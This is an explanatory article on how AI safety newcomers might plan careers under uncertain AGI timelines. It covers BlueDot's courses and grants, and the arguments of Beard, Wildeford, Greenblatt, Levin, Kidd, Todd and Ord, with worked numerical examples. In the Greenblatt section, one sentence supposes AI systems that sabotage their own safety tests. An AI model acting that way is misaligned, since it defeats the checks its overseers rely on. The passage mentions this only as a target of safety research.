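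BlueDot's AGI Strategy course covers how quickly AGI could arrive. BlueDot advertises it with a prediction from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could surpass almost everyone at almost everything "shortly after 2027". BlueDot clearly wants applicants to take early dates seriously, but it does not say they are the reason for the course's five-day format.

BlueDot also began to launch courses more often after automating work its staff had done by hand. Until 2023 it could launch a new course only every four or five months, partly because of this manual work. Moving one student to a different discussion group took five to ten minutes. During 2023 the team built software that automated this and other tasks, and planned to launch a course every month in 2024, but BlueDot dates its monthly courses to 2025 in its own history.

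### The o3 model and the 2030 target

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Its results in coding and mathematics surprised even experts. In 2025 BlueDot gave o3 as its reason for redesigning its courses. It saw the model as evidence that the pace of AI progress had shifted, and considered its existing courses not comprehensive enough for what was coming.

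BlueDot staff interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety about how soon AI might pose major risks, how much it would cost to control and how quickly dangerous capabilities would spread. The experts' proposals ranged from central government control of AI training to fully decentralised training combined with efforts to make society more resilient. BlueDot based its new courses on "defence in depth" rather than choosing between these proposals. Under this principle, several independent protections are safer than one because each will have weaknesses.

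BlueDot described five layers of defence: preventing people from training unacceptably dangerous models, detecting dangerous abilities in existing models, constraining what those models can do, helping society withstand attacks, and helping it adapt to life with AGI. If someone used an AI model to design a pathogen, a country with enough good masks could still keep its hospitals and power stations running, even if the developer's tests had missed the model's skill in biology and the safeguards had failed.

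In response to rapid AI progress, 80,000 Hours stopped producing most material on subjects unrelated to AGI, while BlueDot decided that AI safety needed more kinds of people, including treaty negotiators, economists and crisis responders. BlueDot planned four foundational courses, in AGI strategy, governance, technical safety and "defensive engineering", with advanced courses to follow. In November 2026 it was advertising the first three and its older subject, biosecurity, but not defensive engineering or the advanced courses.

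About two months after launching AGI Strategy, BlueDot estimated that 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and said the field needed 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. It did not explain how it arrived at 100,000. Even over five years, the field would have to more than double every year to reach that number, and Kidd estimated that it was growing by about 25% a year. In October 2026, Erwan estimated that only 2,000 to 3,000 people were working full-time on making AI go well.

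### BlueDot's numbers

BlueDot has published yearly figures for much of its history, but not for every year.

| Year | People trained | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 | Not given |
| 2023 | 900 | Not given |
| 2024 | 3,500 | $5 million |
| 2025 | Not given | $25 million |
| 2026 | Over 10,000, probably the total since 2022 | $71 million in total since its founding |

The first three years add up to 4,800, which fits the figure of about 5,000 that BlueDot gave in 2025. But in its plan for 2024, BlueDot said that more than 2,000 people had already graduated from its AI safety courses, while the yearly figures add up to only 1,300 by then. BlueDot may have counted the earlier reading groups or used a different definition, but it has not explained the difference.

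Later totals are easier to reconcile. A job advertisement gave the number trained as over 7,000, and BlueDot now usually says more than 10,000. Its description of AGI Strategy gives both "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained, perhaps because it updated only one figure. If 10,000 is a total, BlueDot trained at least 5,200 people in 2025 and 2026 together.

The largest proportional rise in the table, from 900 people in 2023 to 3,500 in 2024, was almost complete when OpenAI announced o3, so the model cannot have caused it. The new software and more frequent courses are more likely causes, though neither explains why so many more people wanted to learn about AI safety.

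BlueDot's funding grew later than its courses did. It had raised $34 million in total when it set out its 2030 target, and it raised roughly $37 million more by late 2026. Its staff grew from 5 to 20 over the same period, and it planned to reach 50 within a year. It moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco in 2026.

### From short courses to full-time work

BlueDot now devotes much of its effort to what participants do after a course. It launched AGI Strategy with a $1 million fund for new projects, and attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million. It invited some of them to "incubator weeks", where they worked on plans for AI safety companies. BlueDot said that more talented people were interested in AI safety than existing organisations could absorb, so the field needed new organisations. That reason for supporting founders would apply even if AGI were decades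 away.

BlueDot also pays people to leave their jobs and spend a fixed period moving into AI safety or biosecurity. According to its *Career Transition Grants*, people can apply for $20,000 to $200,000. BlueDot had awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000 each. The application takes about 45 minutes and a decision about two weeks. Applicants must show that they have already begun acting on their plans, for example by publishing research. Recipients must work on the move full-time, report their progress every week, and return any unspent money if they find a full-time job.

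BlueDot generally will not use these grants to pay for a master's degree or a doctorate, because it thinks that for most people neither is the most direct route to useful work. In contrast, 80,000 Hours' 2023 advice treated a doctorate as the usual way to become a research lead. BlueDot may have made this rule to save time, though it does not mention AGI dates when explaining it. It might also think that universities already have ways to fund students. While designing the grants, BlueDot wrote in *The Bridge* that the field's biggest bottleneck was getting the right people to commit fully.

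Smaller grants reach many more people. BlueDot reports in *Grants* that it has given $4.3 million in 1,359 rapid grants of up to $20,000 each, for purposes like testing an idea or holding an event. Media and seed grants account for another $2.3 million. The four types add up to $11.9 million, about $0.7 million less than the total of $12.6 million that BlueDot reports. It does not say where the rest went.

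BlueDot runs in-person courses for people who have already decided to enter the field. The Deep Field Fellowship, from 1 February to 26 March 2027 in San Francisco, covers flights, housing and food. BlueDot's *Programs* promises "Years of AI safety context in eight weeks". BlueDot also invites readers to build a career in AI safety "fast", and MATS's *Dewi Erwan* describes Erwan as helping talented people to have an impact "as fast as possible". Given BlueDot's 2030 target, it is surprising how rarely it tells applicants why they should hurry.

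In September 2026 Erwan set out BlueDot's strategy in an article subtitled "The most important problems still need owners". Two months later a colleague, Li-Lian Ang, published advice for newcomers titled "Don't just get a job, solve the problem". BlueDot's *About this blog* summarises this advice as starting from a problem one wants to solve rather than from the jobs that are open.

BlueDot's earlier work on protective equipment shows why this might help. Its staff spent three weeks studying how to stockpile masks for a severe pandemic, and found fewer than ten people working on it full-time. Someone searching a job board would probably have found no vacancies and might have concluded that nobody needed help, but someone who began with the problem could have noticed that power and food workers had no stockpiles and started an organisation to supply them. The advice suits a field with more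 applicants than jobs, regardless of when AGI arrives.

### A few researchers or many newcomers

BlueDot can grow faster than MATS because it needs less of experienced people's time for each participant. At MATS, a fellow works closely with a senior researcher, and 95% of mentors in the winter of 2023–24 said that supervising one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects. BlueDot needs only one facilitator for each discussion group, so it can teach thousands of people the basics, but it can't give each of them months of research supervision.

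Kidd recommends taking a BlueDot course before applying to MATS. He said that MATS did not put much weight on broad knowledge when selecting fellows, but that people who lacked it could begin a project and then realise they did not know how it fitted into the field. Kidd's and BlueDot's advice differs more for people who are still studying. Kidd might tell a student partway through a doctorate that finishing it was a strong option, but BlueDot would probably pay for the student's move into AI safety only if it did not involve the degree.

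## The case for entering the field within months

Supporters of fast entry think most people who want to work on AI safety should try to join the field within months, through short courses, fellowships and direct applications. Their case holds only if newcomers can become useful that quickly and the next few years matter more than later ones.

### Matt Beard's three-month route

In May 2026 Todd outlined a way to move into AI safety within months. 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* refers readers to a fuller guide by Matt Beard, one of the organisation's advisers. Beard has spoken with hundreds of people who want to reduce the risks from AI but don't know where to start. Beard thinks people from many backgrounds can make the move in three months if they are efficient and driven.

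Beard suggests starting with a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, near the bottom of the 20 to 200 hours that Todd advised in 80,000 Hours' primer. At the half-hour a day Beard recommends, 24 hours would take about seven weeks, so anyone hoping to move in three months would have to begin the other steps at the same time. The aim is to learn enough to convince someone at an AI safety conference, in a half-hour conversation, that one understands the main problems and a few possible solutions. It is often enough to know what a transformer is (the type of neural network behind today's language models) and why it matters, because most jobs don't require the skill to build one.

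Newcomers should also have opinions, even loosely held ones, about how fast AI will progress, which problems are most urgent and which organisations have sensible plans. Employers will want to hear them, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, might hope for different answers than the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, would. Some experienced professionals fail to get jobs because they don't show that they understand the field or the employer's approach to it.

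Beard then recommends testing fit through projects that take a weekend or a few evenings, such as taking a free technical course, writing a blog post about a think tank's report, building a data dashboard or hosting an event. Finding the work miserable is also a useful result. Beard advises most people to consider more options than they otherwise would, read job advertisements to see which skills employers want, and narrow the list as they learn what suits them.

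Beard advises newcomers to apply for a few jobs even if they are unsure how competitive they are, because Beard has seen many people underrate themselves and thinks interviews and work tests teach useful skills anyway. One possible split is a quarter of applications for dream jobs, half for the main target, and the rest for safer jobs outside AI safety that would build specific skills for a year. Fellowships offer quick feedback, a project and references. Fewer of them cater to generalists who manage teams and keep organisations running, so Beard tells these people to apply directly for operations jobs or start their own projects.

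Beard also advises meeting people in the field, if possible by visiting or moving to San Francisco, London or Washington. Half an hour with an expert might teach someone more than a month of studying alone. A recommendation can help because employers struggle to assess thousands of CVs, but many organisations also hire strangers after anonymously marked work tests.

People who still have no offer should practise deliberately and publish what they make. When 80,000 Hours surveyed almost 40 AI safety organisations, it consistently heard that applicants should make their work public so that employers can see what they can do. 80,000 Hours recently hired a man named Luca this way. He had built a careers platform for AI safety, and a contact recommended him when 80,000 Hours began improving its own job board. He still had to pass a multi-stage assessment.

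Beard warns that side projects may not be enough for people with little relevant experience. They might first need to spend a year in an intermediate job, for example in software engineering, communications or a congressional office. Their three-month route then becomes a plan of a year or more, which is close to Todd's 2025 advice for people starting their careers.

Beard says that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. He does not say how many people followed them without finding it, and that could be most of them. Individual accounts vary. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes a move that took three months, while *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes a search with 50 rejections. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 experienced professionals call entering the field their most complicated career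 change.

### Peter Wildeford on planning for sudden opportunities

Most of Beard's advice would be useful even to someone who expected AGI in 2050. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who works on AI policy at the think tank IAPS, gives a reason to hurry in his August 2026 essay *Policy career planning in the age of imminent superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any person at essentially all intellectual work.

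In what Wildeford calls "normal-mode" career planning, impact adds up slowly. A person might have about 2 points of impact a year for 30 years, or 60 in total. Someone who first spent six years on a doctorate, with no impact in that time, would need only 2.5 points a year over the remaining 24 to catch up. A good doctorate could easily make that much difference.

In "superintelligence-mode" planning, most of a person's impact comes in a few short windows that nobody can reliably predict. A government might ignore a proposal for years and then need one within a week. Someone in the second year of a doctorate could miss that chance, even if the degree would have been valuable later. Wildeford therefore recommends preparing broadly, working near the places where opportunities appear, and staying free to change direction. Spending six years on a doctorate before doing any useful work is "perfectly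 defensible" in normal mode, Wildeford writes, but "seems insane" in superintelligence mode.

Wildeford thinks AI will probably be able to fully automate AI R&D in around four years, and gives about a 10% chance that it will within one. But the argument does not require an exact date, and Wildeford has become wary of giving one because it suggests that the time before it will be fairly calm. Policy opportunities may already be appearing as often as once a month, and a proposal that people ignored in March 2026 might interest them in August.

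Wildeford is also optimistic about newcomers, having seen many people go from knowing very little to being a top expert on a narrow policy question within 12 months. Some questions are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and a determined person can read almost everything about them in a few months. Wildeford advises newcomers to study what these experts did week by week, run many small experiments of their own and reconsider their plans every few months. However, Wildeford doesn't name any of the experts in the essay or indicate how many others tried and failed.

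Wildeford compares the coming years with March 2020, when governments suddenly had to respond to COVID-19. The people who mattered most included some who had spent years preparing pandemic plans and others who had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. They were not necessarily the most credentialed epidemiologists.

This is a good argument for flexibility but a weaker one against long training. The people with plans ready had done years of slow work, and the vaccines that companies developed within a year built on decades of laboratory research. A student who began a six-year virology doctorate in 2013 would have finished in time for the pandemic, but one who began in 2018 would not. Neither could have known the date, so each had to judge how likely a pandemic was in the next six years. People also tend to overrate quick reactions in hindsight, because they remember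 the outsiders who were right early and forget the well-placed people who achieved nothing.

Wildeford's other examples include the Cuban missile crisis and the financial crisis of September 2008. In both, a few senior officials made the main decisions, and most had taken many years to reach their positions, so being well placed when a crisis comes can require a long career. Wildeford partly allows for this by recommending that people do steady policy work now while building the relationships and keeping the freedom they need to act when events speed up.

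### Ryan Greenblatt on focusing on early dates

In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people should plan for a wide range of possible dates for AGI. In a reply, Ryan Greenblatt, who is on the technical staff of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with many of Ord's points but thought that most people should focus on short timelines anyway.

Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI R&D within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the same spring, put the chance by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. One reason for the increase was that AI had completed software engineering ("SWE") projects that would take a person months or years. The estimate was unstable, and moved somewhat later again after another week of thought. Some people in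 the industry gave higher odds. Todd told 80,000 Hours that Jack Clark of Anthropic had argued for a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

By Greenblatt's estimates, someone starting a six-year doctorate would more likely than not graduate after AI had taken over AI research. Spending a year in an intermediate job, as Beard suggests, would carry a much smaller risk, about 10% if Wildeford's one-year estimate is right. But Greenblatt also gave a 50% chance that full automation would take more than five years, so these estimates alone are not enough reason for most people to concentrate on scenarios where it happens sooner.

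Greenblatt's main reason for doing so was leverage. If AI came early, fewer people would have worked on its risks, and those who had would have been planning for a world much like the present one. He also thought an early arrival would be more dangerous, leaving more risk to reduce, and he expected people to think more clearly about events that felt close.

Greenblatt also expected work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AGI came late, but thought work aimed at late dates would help less if it came early. For example, if a researcher developed a way to catch AI systems that sabotage their own safety tests and AGI didn't arrive until 2040, others could build on the method in the meantime. A programme that introduces school pupils to AI safety, however, would produce few researchers by 2028. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a tentative research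 note, supports part of Greenblatt's claim, pointing out that work on early scenarios would build a research community whose members could later turn to other problems. But a method designed for today's models could become useless if AI developers switched to a very different kind of system, and such a switch is more likely over 15 years than over two.

Greenblatt used "most people" to mean most of the available labour, weighted by quality, so many individuals could still do something else. The objection he found most persuasive was that work to improve the future beyond preventing an AI takeover might do more good if AGI came late, and some people think such work deserves a large share of the field's effort. Greenblatt disagreed with both points but was very uncertain.

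Even if AI automates AI R&D early, many of the important decisions may come later. Trevor Levin writes in *Timelines to what?* (2026) that Greenblatt endorsed placing about 15% of the importance of AI decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and the other 40% after that. Levin used these figures to compare starting an entry-level policy job in January 2027 with first taking a two-year master's degree that would make a person 40% more effective each year through 2036.

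If each percentage point of importance counts as one point, the person who starts immediately gets 60 points by the end of 2036. The master's student misses the first 15, but the degree increases the value of the remaining 45 to 63, so the master's is slightly better. Levin then assumed that work before 2029 would do three times as much good as work between 2029 and 2036. That raises the first person's total to 90, while the student's stays at 63. Levin concluded that starting immediately was better, comparing it to arriving at a fire sooner "with a less powerful hose".

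Levin acknowledged that the multiplier of three might be totally wrong, but any multiplier above 1.2 favours starting immediately. The result depends just as much on the value of the degree. If the degree doubled a person's effectiveness instead of adding 40%, both options would be worth 90 points even with the threefold multiplier. Someone who would learn a great deal from a degree, or could not get a useful job without one, might therefore accept all of Levin's assumptions about AI and still choose to study.

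### Whether later work can wait

Another argument for preparing for early AGI first holds even if early AGI is not especially likely. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney observes that people who prepare for an early date will have time to change their plans if AGI turns out to be further away, while people who prepare for a late date will not have time if it turns out to be close. One commenter on Delaney's post concluded that people should do the work for short timelines now and the work for long timelines later, if there is still time.

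Suppose a small organisation can spend 2027 either testing AI models that companies are about to release or studying how governments might divide up resources in space. If AGI has not arrived by 2032, the organisation can study space then and will have lost little by waiting, but it will be too late to test the 2027 models before their release.

The argument does not work for projects that have to happen in stages, and Delaney gives community building as an example. A movement that doubled in size every two years would be 32 times as large after ten years. If its founders started four years later, it would be only eight times as large by the same date, and a burst of effort at the end would not make up the difference. Forethought also thinks people should start now on some of the work aimed at later dates. For example, a politician who could influence national AI policy in 2040 may need support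 in a campaign for state office much sooner.

Training also has to happen in stages. A researcher who puts off a topic until 2032 can then study it with existing skills, but someone who puts off a six-year doctorate until then will not finish before 2038. Delaney lists career capital among the investments best suited to medium or long timelines. The postponement argument is therefore more useful for choosing what to work on than for deciding whether to train first.

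Some technical work may even benefit from delay. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* compares such work to sending a probe to Alpha Centauri, because a probe launched in 2040 with better engines would probably overtake one launched in 2025. Similarly, a newcomer might spend six months building a research tool that AI could build in a few days a year later. This supports postponing work that can wait, but it also means that joining the field quickly is not enough, because the newcomer has to find work that people need done before AI can do it cheaply.

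Forethought considered it plausible that researchers and policymakers should focus on short timelines if they already knew the field well and could do direct work immediately. Newcomers are not yet in that position. If AI automated AI R&D two years from now, a newcomer who needed a year to learn would have only one year left to contribute.

### Burnout, abandoned training and the value of student years

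People who believe they have only a few years to prevent a catastrophe may work until they are too exhausted to continue. Beard warns against this, and says that half an hour a day for a few months will take someone much further than a couple of frantic weekends followed by giving up. But half an hour a day for three months is only about 45 hours for all the reading, tests of fit, networking and applications. In the job search described in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, work tests alone took 27 hours over four months. The three-month route is therefore much easier for someone with savings or a grant than for someone fitting it around a full-time job who wants to avoid burnout.

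Another danger is that people will abandon training they can't easily resume. Levin is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's degree and will probably not go back, but still doesn't rule one out for everyone. A master's is a fairly flexible choice, because it remains useful for many kinds of work if nothing decisive happens before 2029. Wildeford doesn't recommend haste for everyone either. When a reader aged 14 or 15 planned to live extremely frugally to do more good, Wildeford advised learning, exploring and keeping options open instead.

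Some people also reject a doctorate because they think they would have no impact until they finished it. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, has heard this from several people seeking career advice and considers it a mistake more about when a career does good than about timelines. Doctoral students often have some income, flexible hours, a position that gives them authority, and a campus full of students they can organise. The PauseAI leader used these advantages to organise for effective altruism at Harvard.

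Wildeford's reasoning can also support staying at university. A doctoral student who studies AI policy and knows people in government may be better placed to take a sudden opportunity than someone who has left to look for a job.

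## The case for planning for later dates as well

Some people who take early AGI seriously still think newcomers should prepare for later dates too. Nobody can predict AGI's arrival to within a few years, and many newcomers could do far more good after several years of training than they can now. In 2023, Ryan Kidd proposed a way to weigh these facts, and in 2026, Benjamin Todd and Toby Ord each made a fuller argument.

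A master's student at the University of Amsterdam described the usual dilemma in *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*. The student had planned to take a doctorate and become a research scientist at a safety organisation. Recent progress in AI then led the student to shorten their forecast to a 50% chance of human-level AI within 15 years. Even that forecast, which is long by the standards of 2026, made engineering look attractive, because it seemed to need much less extra training than a four- or five-year doctorate.

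### Ryan Kidd's rule

Kidd, of MATS, published his method in March 2023 in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. He had seen many people enter AI safety, come to believe that AGI was close and likely to be disastrous, and immediately drop everything else for research that might help if AGI came very soon. He thought many of them lacked the skills or research experience to make much difference in that case.

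He sometimes told such people to write down how likely they thought AGI was in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each year, they should write the plan they would follow if they were certain of that date and estimate how much it would reduce the chance of catastrophe. They should then multiply each estimate by the probability of its year and work towards the plan with the highest result. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives a quantity its highest value, and the "~" before it means "approximately".

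Kidd wrote the post in half an hour, after a few hours' thought, and added several qualifications. People who would hate to have no impact could choose a plan that achieved something in every case, or insist on a minimum impact for the 2027 case. Some research that could start now might also be good preparation for slower work. But Kidd suspected that most people without research experience should have a different plan for each date. A doctorate in a top laboratory would probably make most of them much better at some parts of research, and a job in a young technology industry would make them better at software engineering and operations.

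He also warned against adjusting the probabilities to justify a plan one already liked. Plans should change often, but "hopefully not in predictable ways". Someone who can predict that they will forecast an earlier date next year should forecast an earlier date now.

### Why one year per plan is not enough

Read literally, Kidd's rule scores each plan only in the year it targets, which can give the wrong answer. The numbers in this table are invented.

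| AGI arrives in | Probability | Good done by taking a job now | Good done by training for several years first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 2 units | 0 units |
| 2032 | 40% | 2 units | 2.5 units |
| 2042 | 30% | 2 units | 2.5 units |

Suppose the job is the best plan for 2027 and training is the best plan for 2032. The job would do 2 units of good whether AGI came in 2027, 2032 or 2042, so it is worth 2.0 units on average. Training would do 2.5 units of good in the two later cases and none in the first, so it is worth 1.75 on average. The job is therefore better, but the rule ranks training higher, with a score of 1.0 (40% of 2.5) against 0.6 for the job (30% of 2). Training would be better only if it yielded more than about 2.86 units in the later cases, or if the chance of AGI in 2027 fell below 20%.

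The literal rule can also rank training too low. If the chance of AGI were 60% in 2027 and 20% in each of the two later years, and training would yield 5.5 units in either later year, the rule would score the job at 1.2 and training at 1.1. But added up across all three years, training would be worth 2.2 units and the job 2.0.

Kidd's advice to blend plans partly fixes this, since a blended plan gets credit for doing some good whenever AGI arrives. A commenter on the post suggested a more thorough fix, comparing strategies that include a date for reconsidering. For example, someone might follow one strategy until 2027 and change it if AGI had not arrived, or wait until 2032 to reconsider. In the table's example, a person could take the job, keep it until 2032 and only then start training. If the training were still worth 2.5 units by 2042, this strategy would be worth 2.15 units, more than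 either simple plan.

### Objections from Kidd's readers

Another commenter pointed out that people learn more from following some plans than others. A person who imagines being certain of AGI in 2032 has no reason to look for evidence about timelines or to find out how useful they would be in 2027 or 2042. The three plans from Kidd's method will therefore tend to leave out such learning, although the method depends on revising the estimates later. Revisiting a plan often does little good if following it produces no new evidence. A three-month research project, for example, could be worth doing even if it achieved nothing else, because it might show a student that they dislike research.

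A commenter who expected dangerous AGI in about 15 years tried to work out how long to spend exploring careers. In a well-known mathematical problem, a person sees candidates one at a time and cannot go back to any of them. The best strategy is to look at roughly the first 37% without choosing, then take the next one that beats them all. Over 15 years, that would allow five or six years of exploration. But if the commenter's earlier software job counted as exploration, only about three years were left, and if the computer science degree counted too, less than one. The rule fits careers poorly because people can often return to an option they passed over.

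Two commenters raised objections that supported starting sooner. One thought people overestimated how long it takes to contribute, since a few newcomers had done useful work within their first year, though generally with a background in AI or machine learning. They also thought Kidd's estimates should allow for the growth of the field, because one researcher among 300 probably matters more than one among 1,500. The second commenter had met people who chose a doctorate because they believed they could do nothing if AGI came soon, and thought these people had overlooked governance and outreach. This commenter also expected the field to produce less research in the meantime if everyone followed the rule and did a doctorate, though less of it would be poor.

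A plan based on a correct calculation may still be hard to follow. One commenter gave the example of a person who would do eight times as much good in a late scenario but considers an early one seven times as likely. Preparing for the late scenario would have slightly higher expected value, but the person would spend years acting on an assumption they thought was probably false. The commenter feared that this strain could make them less productive.

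A reader who expected AGI within five years asked why Kidd had not used 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd answered that his dates were significant in his own forecast and a reasonable default given opinion in the field, but that people were free to use others. Anyone applying the method at the end of 2026 would have to choose new dates, because there is no longer time for several years of training before 2027.

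### Benjamin Todd's best year to aim for

In 2025, Todd advised people to plan for a period of 4 to 15 years. In May 2026 interviews about his book, he explained why many should aim for a date somewhat later than the earliest plausible one.

Todd used three scenarios, which he described in most detail in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. In the fastest, AI companies automate AI R&D within one to four years. He told 80,000 Hours that each company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers and might fit five years of progress into one. General-purpose AGI would follow by about 2030, or even 2028.

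In the middle scenario, automation takes until the early 2030s, partly because the supply of computing power grows more slowly once chip factories have no spare capacity. Better algorithms alone might then be unable to cause a sudden acceleration. Todd thought building many more chips could still cause an acceleration, but over three to ten years instead of a few months, with very powerful AI by the end of the 2030s.

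In the slowest scenario, current methods stop improving, additional computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls until someone finds a new approach or the economy grows enough to pay for it. Todd thought this scenario was increasingly unlikely. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, could not see what would cause such a stall, and Todd suggested that the cost of computing might.

Todd took seriously the argument that everyone should act as if the fastest scenario were true, but thought it ignored how much a person's abilities can grow. If AGI arrives in 2029, a student who has just started university might not graduate in time. But someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. So a student might do better to plan for a later date, despite the risk of being too late.

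The best year is the one in which the product of ability, leverage and the probability of AGI arriving that year is highest. Todd described it more loosely as the year when rising ability and falling leverage cross. This table applies the definition to two people, again with invented numbers.

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Leverage | Student's ability | Student's weighted impact | Senior official's ability | Official's weighted impact |
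|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40% | 10 | 1 | 4.0 | 10 | 40.0 |
| 2031 | 30% | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 11 | 19.8 |
| 2034 | 20% | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 12 | 9.6 |
| 2037 | 10% | 3 | 7 | 2.1 | 12 | 3.6 |

The student should aim for 2031, even though 2028 is more likely and help would matter more that year. The official would gain little from more preparation and should concentrate on 2028. Todd reached the same practical conclusion, which also fits his earlier advice that younger people should generally build career capital first.

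The result depends on the forecast. If the chance of AGI in 2028 rose to 70% and the other three fell to 15%, 10% and 5%, even the student should aim for 2028. A target year is only a guide to the kind of plan to look for. To choose between two specific plans, the student would still have to add up what each would achieve in every year, as in the example of the job and the training.

Todd's tenfold or hundredfold increase applies to people who succeed, but most people who enter government never become very influential. If one in ten became ten times as useful as a new graduate, and the rest remained as useful as a new graduate, the average person would become 1.9 times as useful. If the successful tenth became a hundred times as useful, the average would be almost 11 times. The case for spending years advancing in a career therefore depends on how much more good the most successful people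 can do, and on a person's own chance of becoming one of them.

Todd has some evidence that patience can help a career. He told 80,000 Hours that people who took its advice in about 2016 to work on AI are now often very senior in the main nonprofits, safety research teams and governments. But they entered a tiny field and rose as it grew. Someone who joins in 2027 will have many experienced people ahead of them.

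### How long a horizon Todd had in mind

Todd also told The Cognitive Revolution that people should plan for the years in which they can do the most good, which may not be the year AGI arrives. The same idea underlies his 2025 advice and Trevor Levin's estimates of when the most important AI decisions will come.

Todd thought everyone should plan over at least five or ten years. For comparison, he cited a post in which Ajeya Cotra considered whether to get married. She averaged over different AI forecasts and estimated that someone marrying then could expect about ten years of marriage before the world became too strange to plan for.

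Todd argued that people should not neglect their skills even over a five-year horizon. In 2025 he had defended a year of training that made a person 30% more productive, and he now thought that even a 20% gain would make up for the lost year after roughly four or five years. It would actually take six, counting the year of training, so a 20% gain would fall just short over five years. But Todd thought many people could improve by more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

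Todd's view of the pace of AI has changed since those interviews. In an article of 24 October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026), he checked his earlier forecasts and found that many had been too slow. Faster progress makes the early scenarios more likely, which would move the best target year earlier for most people, but it does not make a first-year student any more able to help in 2028.

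### Toby Ord's broad timelines

Kidd's rule and Todd's argument both give people a date to aim for, even if it is a late one. In the essay *Broad Timelines* (18 March 2026), Ord argues that people should avoid organising their plans around any single date. Ord thinks they should have broad timelines that give real weight to dates decades apart, rather than short or long ones.

Ord's forecasts are about transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most people want their plans to pay off before it is reached, and plans that pay off later are likely to be seriously disrupted.

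He gives two reasons for a broad forecast. First, well-informed people disagree, often because they come from different fields and know different things. Someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that almost none of these people see the matter more clearly. Second, many forecasters known for a single date are themselves very unsure.

Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI starts to improve itself very quickly. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. In the distribution that Ord used, the most likely year was 2028, but the chance of reaching the threshold by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

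The same forecast gave a 28% chance during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. A policymaker who heard only "2030" would probably take it to mean three to five years, and might prepare only for the next term. Ord thinks the policymaker would come closer to Kokotajlo's view by concluding that nobody knows.

The other forecasts in the essay are also broad. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for AI that could do all remote work. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo's forecast had since moved later and Erdil's earlier. In Epoch AI's collection of leading forecasts from 2023, the middle 80% of every distribution spanned at least 50 years. Ord's median was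 2038, and his middle 80% ranged from 3 to 100 years away.

Kokotajlo's past median forecasts also support Ord's case for humility. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts them at roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 in December 2022. The thresholds were not always the same, but it is hard to plan a career around a median that moves by about 40 years in under five years.

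A broad forecast rules out ignoring either early or late dates, but it doesn't determine how much weight each should get, so two people with broad forecasts can need different plans. Ord gave about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, while Kokotajlo's figures add up to a 63% chance of expert-level AI by January 2033. The thresholds differ, so the comparison is rough, but someone starting a six-year doctorate in 2026 would probably finish in time on Ord's forecast and probably not on Kokotajlo's.

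### What slow projects can achieve

Ord lists kinds of work that can do a great deal of good, but only after several years. They include founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, completing a doctorate, making a major career change and rising through a government or large company. He also includes training promising students in AI safety or governance. By that standard, even courses and fellowships that help people enter the field quickly are partly preparation for later dates.

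He gives the example of a book, allowing about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and give it time to have an effect. On his forecast, there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first. The project therefore loses 20% of the expected value it would have had if AI were no concern, which is a fairly small loss for something that could be much better than the alternatives.

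The calculation assumes that a book has its full value as long as it comes out before transformative AI. But a book's influence usually builds over many years, so one published two years before transformative AI would do much less than one published two decades before, and Ord's discount is probably too small. He also argues for direct work now because AI safety is currently neglected, and thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. Counting only the one in five risk of being too late, a slow project has to be 1.25 times as good as a quick one to be the better choice. If direct work is also worth twice as much now as it will be later, the slow project has to be 2.5 times as good.

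Ord thinks slow projects often meet such a threshold, because a person's best option is commonly several times better than the next best. He guesses, without offering data, that people whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should stick with it in about half of cases, after accounting for AI.

Ord draws his examples from his own career. In 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe told Ord about a new field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because he feared AGI was too close, but he has since met many people who work on those threats because they read it. These examples show that slow projects can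 succeed on a large scale, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens, because few people remember the organisations that soon closed or the books that sold poorly.

### Preparing for a different world

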